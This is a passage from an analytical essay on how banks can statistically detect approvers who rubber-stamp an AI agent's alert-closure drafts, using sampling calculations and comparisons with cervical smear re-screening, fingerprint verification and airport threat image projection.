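A careful approver is therefore less than twice as likely to have a clean month as one who never looks. If a manager initially thought an approver was equally likely to be either, a clean month should raise the estimated chance that she is careful from 50 to about 64 per cent. Acting on a single finding would be unfair, because in a team of ten careful approvers at least one would have a finding in 91 per cent of months.

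If the bank waited for two findings in a month, it would catch a rubber-stamper only 19 per cent of the time. The death rates of individual surgeons' patients, which England's health service began publishing in 2013, are nearly as poor at identifying bad surgeons. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) calculated how often such figures would do so in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*. The typical surgeon had done 55 colon cancer operations in three years, and about 3 per cent of patients died within 90 days. The figures would identify a surgeon whose patients died three times as often only about 20 per cent of the time. They concluded that a death rate in the normal range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

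### How many files it takes

Suppose the bank accepts a 5 per cent chance of flagging a careful approver and wants at least an 80 per cent chance of flagging a rubber-stamper, which statisticians call the power of the test. It needs a sample size *n* and a number of findings *k* at which it will act. If *p* is the finding rate, the chance of *k* or more findings is

1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k − 1

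where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* files from *n*. With *p* at 0.0048 the result must be no more than 0.05, and with *p* at 0.016 it must be at least 0.80.

The smallest sample that meets both conditions is 493 files, with action taken if six or more findings turn up. A careful approver would reach six about 3 per cent of the time, and a rubber-stamper just over 80 per cent. At 50 files a month, collecting the sample takes almost ten months, during which the rubber-stamper would wrongly close nearly 200 alerts. In a team of ten careful approvers, the chance of flagging at least one is nearly 30 per cent, so a flag should lead to a closer look before any disciplinary hearing.

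A slightly larger sample can have less power. With 545 files, the bank can act at six findings, and its power is 87 per cent. With 546, acting at six would produce slightly too many false alarms, so the threshold rises to seven and the power falls to 77 per cent. *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018), a statistics paper, describes this effect in tests on proportions. It also develops a sequential test, which updates the evidence as results arrive and stops once they are clear enough. By the usual approximation, a standard sequential test would need about 240 files on average here, though some approvers would need many more.

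Harrison and colleagues suggest analysing rare events mainly for whole hospitals, and the bank could likewise pool its approvers' samples. The team's combined sample is 500 files a month, enough to distinguish ten rubber-stampers from ten careful approvers in a single month. But if only two of the ten were rubber-stamping, the same test would flag the team about 14 per cent of the time.

### What happens when the agent improves

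If a new version of the agent is wrong in only 0.2 per cent of drafts, every finding rate falls to a tenth of what it was.

| | Agent wrong in 2 per cent | Agent wrong in 0.2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts per approver each month | 20 | 2 |
| Rubber-stamper's chance of a clean month | 45 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Careful approver's chance of a clean month | 79 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Files needed to tell them apart | 493 | 4,940 |
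| Time needed at 50 files a month | 10 months | Over 8 years |

Sampling reveals less about the approver when the agent is better. Similarly, few patients die after thyroid operations, and Harrison and colleagues calculate that a surgeon is unlikely to do enough of them in a whole career to give a good chance of detecting a death rate five times the average.

The bank is still better off with the new agent. A rubber-stamper using it leaves two wrong closures a month, whereas a careful approver using the old agent left six. The risk is that the agent gets worse, perhaps because criminals change their methods, when nobody has examined a draft for years.

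A better agent also makes it harder to pay approvers for accuracy. Suppose examining a draft properly costs an approver $3 worth of effort, and the bank pays her a bonus for each alert she decides correctly. Her effort raises the chance of a correct decision by 2 per cent × 70 per cent, or 1.4 percentage points. The bonus must therefore exceed $214 per alert to make the effort worthwhile. With the better agent, it must exceed about $2,140.

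Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this using the same model of errors. If pay depends only on whether the work proves correct, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Their proof covers random spot checks and complicated bonus formulas, so linking bonuses to QA scores wouldn't avoid the problem. It assumes that workers care only about money and effort, which is too bleak a view of most compliance staff. They propose planting tasks on which the AI is wrong, a method examined in the section on airport screening.

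### Why correct closures can't identify a rubber-stamper

In the original example, 980 of each approver's 1,000 drafts are right. No examination of those files, however expert, can tell whether she looked at the evidence. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The agent produces the same mix of drafts whether or not the approver will examine them.
- She accepts a right draft unchanged in either case.
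- The file holds only the draft, her acceptance, her name and a time that doesn't depend on whether she looked.

Let *f* be any file that could result from a right draft. Under these assumptions,

P(f | right, accepted, looked) = P(f | right) = P(f | right, accepted, did not look)

because looking changes neither the draft nor anything else that goes into the file. The files from the two kinds of approval therefore have the same probability distribution.

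Now take any test of the file, such as a scorecard, an expert's hunch or a language model trained on a million closures. Let t(f) be the probability that it flags file *f*. Its overall chance of flagging an approval is

Σ t(f) × P(f), summed over all possible files

P(f) is the same for both kinds of approval, so the total is also the same. A test that flags 90 per cent of the unexamined approvals will also flag 90 per cent of the examined ones, so it does no better than picking files at random.

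Re-investigation doesn't solve this problem. It adds the bank's underlying data, but those data are the same whether or not the approver read the file, so the file and the data together still have the same distribution in both cases. Adding more files of this kind doesn't help either.

Only the wrong drafts in the sample can therefore show whether an approver is careful or rubber-stamping. The careful approver corrects 14 wrong drafts a month that the rubber-stamper would approve, and the other 986 alerts end the same way for both. On average, a sample of 50 alerts contains fewer than one of those 14.

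*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which a person agreed with an AI system, to look for rubber-stamping. Such an audit can find wrong drafts that were accepted. It can detect rubber-stamping of correct drafts only if the record contains something that depends on whether the person looked at the case. The paper also recommends requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, which would help if someone who had read only the draft could not write a convincing reason.

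Data protection law may lead banks to keep fuller records. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers automated decision-making (ADM) that significantly affects people. It tells organisations to record how a human was involved and to make that involvement active in every decision, since occasional spot checks are not enough. Dismissing an alert may fall outside these rules because it usually changes nothing for the customer. And the proof would still hold if the record showed only an approver's name.

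Real approvals can depart slightly from the assumptions. A careful approver may escalate some borderline alerts that the agent was right to dismiss, so the files she accepts will contain fewer borderline cases. Approvals only seconds apart in the activity logs can also be evidence of rubber-stamping.

### What a clean sample can rule out

A sample with no findings does at least put a ceiling on the error rate. If the true finding rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

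p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works well for samples of more than about 30. Drug safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on how common a side effect could be if it never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

For a clean month of 50 files, the ceiling on the rate of findings is 3/50, or 6 per cent. The re-reviewer misses a fifth of wrong closures, so the ceiling on the rate of wrong closures is 6 ÷ 0.8, or 7.5 per cent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical researchers, similarly advises anyone who sees a count of zero to ask how thorough the search was. The rubber-stamper's true error rate here is 2 per cent, so a clean month can't rule out a rate more than three times hers.

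Ruling out her finding rate of 1.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take 186 clean files in a row. Even a careful approver would produce 186 clean files in a row only 41 per cent of the time.

OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for US bank examiners, uses the exact version of the same calculation:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here *C* is the desired confidence and *p* is the highest acceptable error rate. At 95 per cent confidence, examiners need 59 files with no errors to show that the error rate is below 5 per cent, 99 for 3 per cent and 299 for 1 per cent. If one of the 59 files has an error, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 5 to 7.79 per cent.

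The number of files in the population doesn't appear in the formula, and the handbook calls the sample size "independent of the population size". A fixed percentage therefore gives very different results for approvers with different workloads:

| Drafts a month | 5 per cent sample | Chance of at least one finding against a rubber-stamper |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 15 per cent |
| 1,000 | 50 | 55 per cent |
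| 10,000 | 500 | Over 99.9 per cent |

A random sample of 50 files is almost as informative about 100,000 closures as about 1,000. Population size matters when the sample is a large share of the total, since a team that re-investigates every closure has no sampling error. But even a full re-investigation may reveal little about the approver's habits. If a rubber-stamper handles only 60 drafts and QA re-investigates them all, QA will still find nothing wrong 38 per cent of the time.

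Doubling the sample to 10 per cent would mean checking 100 of the invented team's files a month, and a rubber-stamper would still have one clean month in five. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives 10 per cent as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs.

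The OCC formula also requires examiners to choose the files at random, and its sample sizes assume that they expect to find no errors in the sample. A careful approver on the invented team would have only a 24 per cent chance of getting through 299 files without a finding, although her true rate of wrong closures is 0.6 per cent, which is below the 1 per cent limit.

### Counting what the approver changes

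QA sees 50 of the approver's decisions, but the bank's system can count how often she changed the draft's decision in all 1,000. Her expected change rate is *w × c*, or 1.4 per cent for a careful approver, which is about 14 changes a month. The chance that she makes none is

(1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000075

or about one in 1.3 million. A rubber-stamper who accepts everything makes none every month. A month without a change is therefore very strong evidence that an approver isn't catching errors at the careful rate, and the bank doesn't need to re-investigate a single file to count it.

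The bank could also flag any approver who makes seven or fewer changes in a month, rather than waiting for one who makes none. This rule would flag a careful approver in about 3 per cent of months. An approver who examines only every other draft would average seven changes a month, so it would flag her in about 60 per cent of months.

With the better agent, a careful approver would average only 1.4 changes a month and make none in about a quarter of months. One month without changes is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping, although a careful approver would have three in a row only 1.5 per cent of the time. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes guidance that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation, but even an excellent reviewer would agree with 99.86 per cent of this agent's recommendations.

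A count of changes therefore means little without an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. By the rule of three, no changes in 1,000 drafts implies that *w × c* is below about 0.3 per cent, so the highest plausible catch rate is 0.3 per cent divided by *w*:

| Agent's error rate | Highest plausible catch rate after no changes in 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 30 per cent |
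| 0.5 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 0.2 per cent | No limit |

Re-reviewers can produce the estimate by judging the original draft as well as the final decision, and by including alerts that the approver escalated. The approvers' own changes can't provide it, for the same reason that Sardine's accuracy measure is unreliable. Under the EDPS checklist, samples should also contain different types of outcome. If QA sampled only closures, it would miss errors that careful approvers had corrected and make the agent look better than it is.

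The estimate of the agent's error rate doesn't need to be very precise. In two months, the team's combined sample contains 1,000 drafts. If the re-reviewers find 16 wrong ones, the Wilson interval used for Coinbase runs from about 1.0 to 2.6 per cent. Allowing for the fifth of errors they miss, the agent's error rate is between about 1.2 and 3.2 per cent. Even at the bottom of that range, a careful approver would have only about one chance in 6,000 of changing nothing in a month. The bank can use the same estimate for all ten approvers, as long as it assigns drafts to them at random.

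A low change rate still doesn't prove that an approver isn't looking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents tested the agents' work and looked at the results, but not in the way that would have revealed a hidden defect, so their oversight failed. An approver who conscientiously opens the caterer's transactions but never searches for the owner's other accounts could have a change rate near zero. She and the rubber-stamper would both need attention, but she would need training, and a warning about carelessness would be unjust.

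### Cosmetic and needless changes

An approver who knows that the bank counts changes can easily produce some, most simply by rewording the draft, so the bank should count only changes to the decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and AI agents, has a field that separates edits that refine the agent's explanation from those that replace its decision.

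Needless escalations are a more serious problem. If a rubber-stamper escalates 14 alerts at random each month, her change rate matches the careful approver's, but she still closes nearly all the wrong drafts. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates alongside reviews of individual cases, and warns that a high rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight.

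The best cases to review are the alerts that approvers escalated. Under the assumptions here, all 14 of the careful approver's escalations are justified. The rubber-stamper's random escalations would include an average of 0.28 justified ones a month, and in about three months out of four there would be none. Investigators have to look at escalated alerts anyway, so the bank would soon notice the difference.

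She could improve her record without opening a transaction by escalating the drafts that mention the largest sums. A bank that set a minimum change rate would also tempt careful approvers to escalate harmless alerts in a month when the agent made few mistakes.

### Changing the assumptions

The sample size of 493 depends on all the invented rates. The table varies one rate at a time and keeps the same limits on false alarms and power.

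| Assumption changed | Rubber-stamper's finding rate | Careful approver's finding rate | Files needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 per cent | 0.48 per cent | 493 |
| Agent wrong in 1 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 0.24 per cent | About 990 |
| Re-reviewer finds every wrong closure | 2 per cent | 0.6 per cent | About 390 |
| Re-reviewer finds half | 1 per cent | 0.3 per cent | About 790 |
| Careful approver catches 90 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 0.16 per cent | About 190 |
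| Careful approver catches 50 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 0.8 per cent | About 1,100 |
| Careless approver catches 20 per cent | 1.28 per cent | 0.48 per cent | About 800 |

Even a perfect re-reviewer would need nearly eight months at 50 files a month. A file review would do much worse, needing almost 4,000 files if it found only one wrong closure in ten. Stricter standards, which might suit a decision about someone's job, also require many more files. With a 1 per cent limit on false alarms and 90 per cent power, a perfect re-reviewer would need about 960.

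The assumption that re-reviewers never fault a correct closure is generous. If they wrongly faulted 1 per cent of correct closures, the finding rates would become about 2.6 and 1.5 per cent, and the bank would need nearly 1,000 files. Most of the findings against the careful approver would then be the re-reviewers' mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the re-reviewer's misses are unrelated to the approver's, although both will probably struggle with the same alerts. Suppose 14 of the 20 wrong drafts are easy, and both the careful approver and the re-reviewer catch them all. The careful approver misses the other six, and the re-reviewer would catch only two of them if she saw all six. Her overall catch rate is still 80 per cent, but the careful approver's finding rate falls to 0.2 per cent, so the bank needs only about 270 files to tell the two approvers apart. This overlap makes rubber-stamping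 easier for QA to detect, but it also means QA finds fewer of the errors that careful approvers miss.

The assumption that the agent's errors are independent matters most for the change-rate test. Suppose all 20 wrong drafts come from one fault, such as a failure to search the accounts of company owners, and a careful approver has a 70 per cent chance of knowing to look there. She will correct either all 20 or none. The chance that she changes nothing is then 30 per cent instead of one in 1.3 million, so the bank should sort the agent's known errors by cause before accusing anyone.

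## Cervical smear laboratories, which re-screen a tenth of negative results

The worked calculation assumed that a re-reviewer finds 80 per cent of wrong closures. Cervical smear laboratories have tried to measure the equivalent figure for their own re-screening, and the estimate from one large trial was 27 per cent.

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from a woman's cervix. A technician called a cytotechnologist examines the cells on a slide under a microscope, looking for changes that could lead to cancer. Most slides are normal, just as most alerts are harmless. A missed abnormality can be very serious, but nobody notices it at the time because the woman gets a normal result.

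### The 10 per cent rule

During the 1980s, US news media reported heavily on poor work in smear laboratories and lax government enforcement. The coverage helped bring about a 1988 law on laboratory standards, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The regulations under that law require laboratories to re-screen at least 10 per cent of the cases that cytotechnologists read as negative. The laboratory must choose the cases at random from its whole caseload and include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist then reads them again. The current text of the regulations is in *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), published by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, unrelated to the law firm mentioned earlier).

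The first reader should not know which slides the laboratory will re-screen, so she can't be careful with only those. Banks that sample after closure get only part of this protection. If approvers learn that QA favours high-risk customers and large sums, they can open the records for those alerts and approve the rest without looking. Only the random part of the sample could then reveal the unread approvals.

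The laboratory must also finish the re-screen before it reports the results. Banks would call this quality control, because a mistake the re-screener catches never reaches the patient. A bank could do the same by holding a random tenth of its dismissals open until a second person has worked them.

The regulations also limit workloads. Nobody may read more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, and laboratories must not treat that maximum as a target. Each reader also has a personal limit, based partly on her re-screening results, and the laboratory reassesses it at least every six months. An approver who closes alerts without reviewing them can get through far more than 100 a day, and the banking rules described earlier do not prevent this.

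### What a tenth of the negatives can reveal

The CDC gives an example of how a laboratory measures its misses. The first readers find 20 abnormal slides among 1,000. Someone then re-screens the other 980 and finds five more. The false-negative rate, which is the share of abnormal slides that the first readers missed, is

5 ÷ (20 + 5) = 20 per cent

The CDC says a rate above 20 per cent may be a reason to investigate. Manual reading can achieve a rate of about 5 per cent at best.

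The rule asks for only a tenth of that re-screening. A random 98 of the 980 negatives would contain half a missed case on average, and the laboratory has to multiply whatever it finds by ten. Even with a perfect re-screener, the results would look like this:

| Missed cases in the 98 slides | Chance | Estimated false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 per cent | 0 per cent |
| One | 33 per cent | 33 per cent |
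| Two or more | 8 per cent | 50 per cent or higher |

None of these estimates is near the true rate of 20 per cent. A big laboratory can pool a year of results, but judging one person takes much longer. A cytotechnologist who read 20,000 slides a year at these rates would miss 100 abnormal ones, and the re-screened tenth would include about ten of them.

The share of slides a laboratory gets right is no better a guide. In 1993, a Rhode Island hospital arranged a review of almost 30,000 slides after inspectors found substantial deficiencies in its laboratory. The laboratory had been right in 99.4 per cent of cases, but more than 99 per cent of slides reported as negative usually are negative. If it had found 20 abnormal slides in every 1,000 and missed another six, its false-negative rate would have been 23 per cent. The hospital's own figure for a year's slides was below 12.5 per cent, according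 to CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, so the laboratory had presumably found more than 20 abnormal slides in every 1,000. A bank's pass rate of 97 per cent is just as hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts deserved escalation.

### How much the second reader misses

Most US laboratories that measure themselves by re-screening report that their readers catch well over 95 per cent of abnormal slides, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009). In large blinded studies, this catch rate, or sensitivity, is about 80 per cent.

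The higher figure comes from the laboratories' own counts. In the CDC's table of published studies, one university laboratory re-screened a random sample of 2,124 negative slides and put its false-negative rate at 1.6 per cent, which implies a catch rate of over 98 per cent. An independent laboratory with 15 years of random samples reported false-negative rates of 4 to 11 per cent. But two university centres that re-screened 19,474 consecutive slides found a rate of 30 per cent, even though they excluded borderline abnormalities. The 80 per cent figure comes from Renshaw's 2002 review of the blinded studies.

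The gap could arise if re-screeners miss most of what they are looking for. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed 25,124 slides from a trial of AutoPap, a machine that reads slides, and found that people doing routine re-screening missed 73 per cent of the remaining abnormal slides. The re-screeners therefore caught 27 per cent, which the 2009 paper rounds to 30. They caught none of the slides with anything more serious than a borderline abnormality, though there were very few of these.

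The 27 per cent is uncertain. The re-screeners found 11 abnormal slides, which implies there were about 41 to find, and the Wilson method used for Coinbase gives an interval of about 16 to 42 per cent. Even at the top of that range, re-screening would miss more than half of the abnormal slides.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 abnormal slides and its first readers catch 80. Re-screeners who catch 27 per cent of abnormal slides then check all the negatives and find about five of the other 20. The laboratory counts 5 misses out of 85 abnormal slides and reports a catch rate of 94 per cent. If the re-screeners catch only 16 per cent, it reports 96 per cent. Renshaw's figures can therefore explain most of the gap between 80 and 95 per cent, and perhaps all of it.

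Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a consultant's comments for a US advisory committee, points out that quite different laboratories can end up with nearly the same score. The last column here applies the CDC's formula to his examples:

| First readers' true catch rate | Re-screeners' catch rate | Catch rate the laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 95 per cent |
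| 80 per cent | 25 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 95 per cent |

As Gill says, poor re-screening makes the original screening appear better, so a laboratory has little incentive to re-screen well. A bank's QA team has the same problem, because training its re-reviewers to search more widely would raise the bank's measured error rate.

Re-screeners may do so badly for either of two reasons, and which one is right matters for detecting rubber-stamping. The first is that a trained colleague has already removed the easy cases, leaving slides with a few odd cells in a corner. If so, re-screeners would do much better on slides that nobody had read, perhaps catching the usual 80 per cent. The second is that they expect to find nothing because almost every slide they check is normal. In that case, they might miss the easy cases too.

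The two explanations lead to very different sample sizes for the invented team of approvers. The agent is wrong in 2 per cent of drafts, and a careful approver catches 70 per cent of those.

| Why re-reviewers miss errors | Finding rate, rubber-stamper | Finding rate, careful approver | Files needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The easy errors have gone | 1.6 per cent | 0.16 per cent | About 190 |
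| They expect to find nothing | 0.54 per cent | 0.16 per cent | Nearly 1,500 |

Both explanations are probably partly true, and the trial can't separate them. A bank can't make hard alerts easier, but it can influence what its re-reviewers expect.

Neither explanation helps with closures that were right. Gill calls a correct negative from a reader who looked badly, or not at all, a "false true negative". He cites a laboratory that re-screened 200,000 slides in three months, about 3,000 for each of its 65 cytotechnologists, and reported no errors by 33 of them. At the rates in the CDC's example, and with a 27 per cent catch rate, re-screening should have found about four errors per person, and only about one person in 70 would have had none. Gill's suspicion of the re-screening seems reasonable, although the slides may have been unevenly divided or the readers exceptionally good.

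### Other ways to check negative slides

British laboratories mostly chose a quick look at everything. In Wales, the recommendation was a one-minute re-screen of every slide that the first reader thought negative or inadequate, Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, reports. By 1999 all Welsh laboratories and 96 per cent of English ones reviewed slides rapidly. (At least two Welsh laboratories also added slides they knew to be abnormal, a method that the section on airport screening takes up.)

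Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, combined 14 studies of the method. They concluded that a full re-screen of a random tenth would find 4.7 times fewer extra abnormal slides than a rapid review of all the negatives, and 7.9 times fewer high-grade ones, which are the most likely to become cancer. According to Arbyn and Schenck's pooled results, rapid review finds an abnormality in 0.18 per cent of slides and a high-grade one in 0.02 per cent. For 100,000 negative slides, that works out as follows:

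| | Full re-screen of a random tenth | One-minute review of every slide |
|---|---|---|
| Slides read | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Reading time | 800 hours | About 1,670 hours |
| Extra abnormal slides found | About 38 | 180 |
| High-grade slides among them | Two or three | 20 |

The 800-hour figure is based on the fastest pace that US rules allow. Rapid review takes about twice as long in total, but finds more than twice as many abnormal slides per hour. Gill is unconvinced and says there is "no free lunch" with any rapid method.

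A bank could try something similar by having a second person spend a minute on every dismissed alert, looking only at a list of the customer's connected accounts. That might well have caught the caterer's owner. But a minute is enough for a slide because a trained screener can scan much of it quickly, whereas reviewing many alerts involves reading transactions in order. A reviewer who had the agent's draft would probably spend the minute reading it.

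Another method puts the quick look before the full reading. At a Montreal hospital, Renshaw and colleagues had a cytotechnologist spend 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 smears, then had a second read the smear in full without knowing the first result. If either thought a slide abnormal, a pathologist decided.

This order lets the laboratory measure how good the quick look is. Suppose the full readers find 85 abnormal slides, of which the quick readers had flagged 51, or 60 per cent. The quick readers also flagged nine abnormal slides that the full readers missed. If those nine are also 60 per cent of those missed, the full readers missed 15 and caught 85 per cent. Ordinary re-screening of negatives can't provide this correction, because the re-screened slides include none already known to be abnormal. The method still somewhat overstates the share of abnormal slides the readers catch if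 both groups miss the same difficult ones.

The Montreal laboratory's overall catch rate was 85 per cent in one period and 88 per cent in the next, much closer to the rates in the blinded studies than to the usual 95 per cent. Individuals' rates ranged from 64 to 100 per cent. Some of that range must be due to chance, since one person handled only 281 slides, which would have included about nine abnormal ones at the laboratory's usual rate.

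A bank could have someone briefly check the raw transactions for a random share of alerts, without seeing the draft, before the alerts reach the approver. The bank could then use the alerts that approvers escalate for good reason to measure how much the check catches. A rubber-stamper escalates nothing, so the bank would have to work out the check's catch rate from her colleagues' alerts and apply it to hers.

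The same study tested an easier substitute, the number of slides each reader calls abnormal. This is similar to counting how often an approver changes a draft. When the laboratory's catch rate was 85 per cent, people who called more slides abnormal also caught more, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.28 when the catch rate was 88 per cent, and there was none in a group selected to average 95 per cent. These numbers are rough because each comparison had only 11 to 15 people, and selecting a group of good readers would weaken any correlation. Still, the results fit the earlier calculation, in which the change rate worked well for an agent that made many mistakes and poorly for a better one.

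Laboratories can also choose slides by risk. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) describes a laboratory that re-screened every negative slide from clinics where more than 20 per cent of results were positive, and 5 per cent of the negatives from other clinics. The false-negative fraction was 5.9 per cent in the targeted groups, against 3 per cent in a random tenth. Like a bank's risk-weighted sample, this method finds more mistakes for the same effort but doesn't measure the laboratory's overall error rate.

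Banks could also copy another kind of targeted review from US laboratories. When a patient has cancer or a high-grade abnormality, CMS requires the laboratory to re-examine any of her negative slides it holds from the past five years. Such reviews find far more missed abnormalities than random ones. In one study in the CDC's table, 22.7 per cent of the earlier negative slides showed a definite abnormality. A bank that files a SAR on a customer, or receives a subpoena about one, could reopen the alerts it closed on that customer. If one approver had dismissed several of them despite plain evidence in the transactions, that would be stronger evidence about her than months of clean random samples, as long as the re-reviewers judged her fairly.

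### Checking without knowing the first answer

Reviewers find it hard to judge a decision fairly once they know how the case turned out. Austin (1997), in *Results of Blinded Rescreening of Papanicolaou Smears Versus Biased Retrospective Review*, argues that experts who review a slide for a lawsuit tend to over-report abnormalities. They know that the patient became ill, they have more time than the original reader, and they face no consequences for a false alarm. A QA re-reviewer who knows about a later subpoena would have a similar advantage over the person who approved the alert's closure.

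The re-reviewer of an ordinary closed alert knows that the bank found nothing suspicious and has the agent's reasons in front of her, which pushes her towards agreeing with the closure. Under the US rule, the first reader of a smear doesn't know whether it will be re-screened, but the re-screener does know the first result, because the laboratory gives her only negatives.

Extra information about a patient can affect how a smear is read. In *HPV DNA Testing With Cytology Triage in Cervical Cancer Screening*, Richardson, El-Zein and colleagues (2015) had cytotechnologists re-read 1,767 smears from Canada, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Brazil. This time the readers knew whether each woman had human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer, but not the result of the first reading. Among women with the virus, 109 results changed from negative to positive and eight changed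 from positive to negative. Many of the new positives were false alarms.

The women without the virus are a closer match for closed alerts, because a negative HPV test, like a recommendation to dismiss, suggests there is nothing to find. Among 353 such women in the Brazilian study, 60 results changed from positive to negative and 20 from negative to positive. But in the Canadian study none of 271 changed, and in the Congolese study only four of 228 did. Nobody re-read the smears without the HPV result for comparison, so part of the Brazilian shift may be ordinary inconsistency between readings, and some of the 60 changes were probably correct. The Brazilian study is good evidence that knowing about a positive HPV test makes readers see more abnormalities, but weaker evidence that knowing about a negative one makes them see fewer.

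In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner, who knew the first had already made the match, confirmed it, and a supervisor agreed. Mayfield spent about two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man. The FBI later introduced blind verification for some prints, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion.

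The second and third FBI opinions were not independent of the first, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. An agent's draft, an approver's click and a QA pass can agree in the same way. In the Mayfield case, the Spanish police knew the FBI's conclusion but still doubted it, and they settled the matter by finding another man's prints to compare, so blind review alone was not the solution.

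Blind re-investigation, as Sphinx proposes, would hide the draft from the re-reviewer, but if her queue contained only closed alerts, she would still know that someone had dismissed every one. The bank should therefore mix in some alerts that approvers escalated. Smear auditors do something similar. In the Polish audit reported in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (2023), Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski added two other slides for each suspected miss, and three pathologists read the whole set independently.

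Adding one escalated alert for every four closures would increase the re-reviewer's work by a quarter. The bank could then estimate her catch rate from how often she dismissed alerts that investigators had gone on to report. The estimate would be too high, because it would include only cases that an approver had managed to spot.

### Evidence outside the slide

A slide holds all the evidence its readers are supposed to judge. Two people can look at the same cells years apart, and a panel of pathologists can usually settle a disagreement. The evidence needed to judge an alert may lie outside the file, on a festival's website, in a phone call to the customer, or in an account at another bank, and some of it may be gone when QA picks up the file. The total number of wrong closures is also unclear, because people find more as they search more widely. A re-reviewer's catch rate is therefore harder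 to define, let alone measure, than a re-screener's.

The CDC distinguishes laboratory errors, in which the reader misses abnormal cells on the slide, from sampling errors, in which the cells never reached the slide. Re-screening cannot correct a sampling error. The caterer's draft has a similar problem if the agent never retrieved the owner's account. When a laboratory closes because of bad work, the CDC's advisers prefer to ask women back for a new smear instead of re-reading the old slides. A bank can do the equivalent by re-investigating the alert, with the advantage that the old transactions are still available.

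Repeat tests make smear errors less dangerous. If a laboratory misses 25 per cent of abnormal slides, the chance of missing a lasting abnormality three years running is 1.6 per cent, provided each reading is independent. A launderer may also set off several alerts, but an agent that doesn't search the owner's accounts this year probably won't search them next year either. It may cite the earlier closure as a reason to dismiss the new alert, as the caterer's draft did with last July's deposits.

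## Airport X-ray screening and the use of planted test cases

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb in a passenger's bag, so many airports use software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag. This method is called threat image projection (TIP). A screener who spots the weapon presses a button, and the screen immediately shows that it was a test. She then examines the bag again without the inserted image, because it might contain a real weapon too. If she presses the button when there is no test, her colleagues search the bag.

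Airports typically insert a test image into the X-rays of 1 to 4 per cent of bags, and the system records each test as a hit or a miss. At many airports in the EU, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass an exam before going back to work.

### How well the scores predict real detection

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint in their bags.

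Screeners who did better on the projected images also found more of the real items. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in a screener's TIP score. Screeners passed 79 per cent of the covert tests overall. Based on that average, a screener one standard deviation above the mean TIP score would pass about 85 per cent, and one equally far below it about 72 per cent. An earlier, much smaller study, which Buser and colleagues cite, found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

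The scores overstated screeners' performance, however, because screeners found a larger share of the projected weapons than of the real ones. One likely reason is that some projected images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. The screeners considered 34 per cent unrealistic, either because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or because it was somewhere no terrorist would have put it, as with a gun on top of a small purse. They considered 8 per cent of the images unrealistic when the weapon was projected into a bag, and 65 per cent when it was projected onto loose items in a tray.

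It also takes many tests to compare individuals. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and the rest is noise. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 tests per screener. More tests improve it according to a standard formula:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

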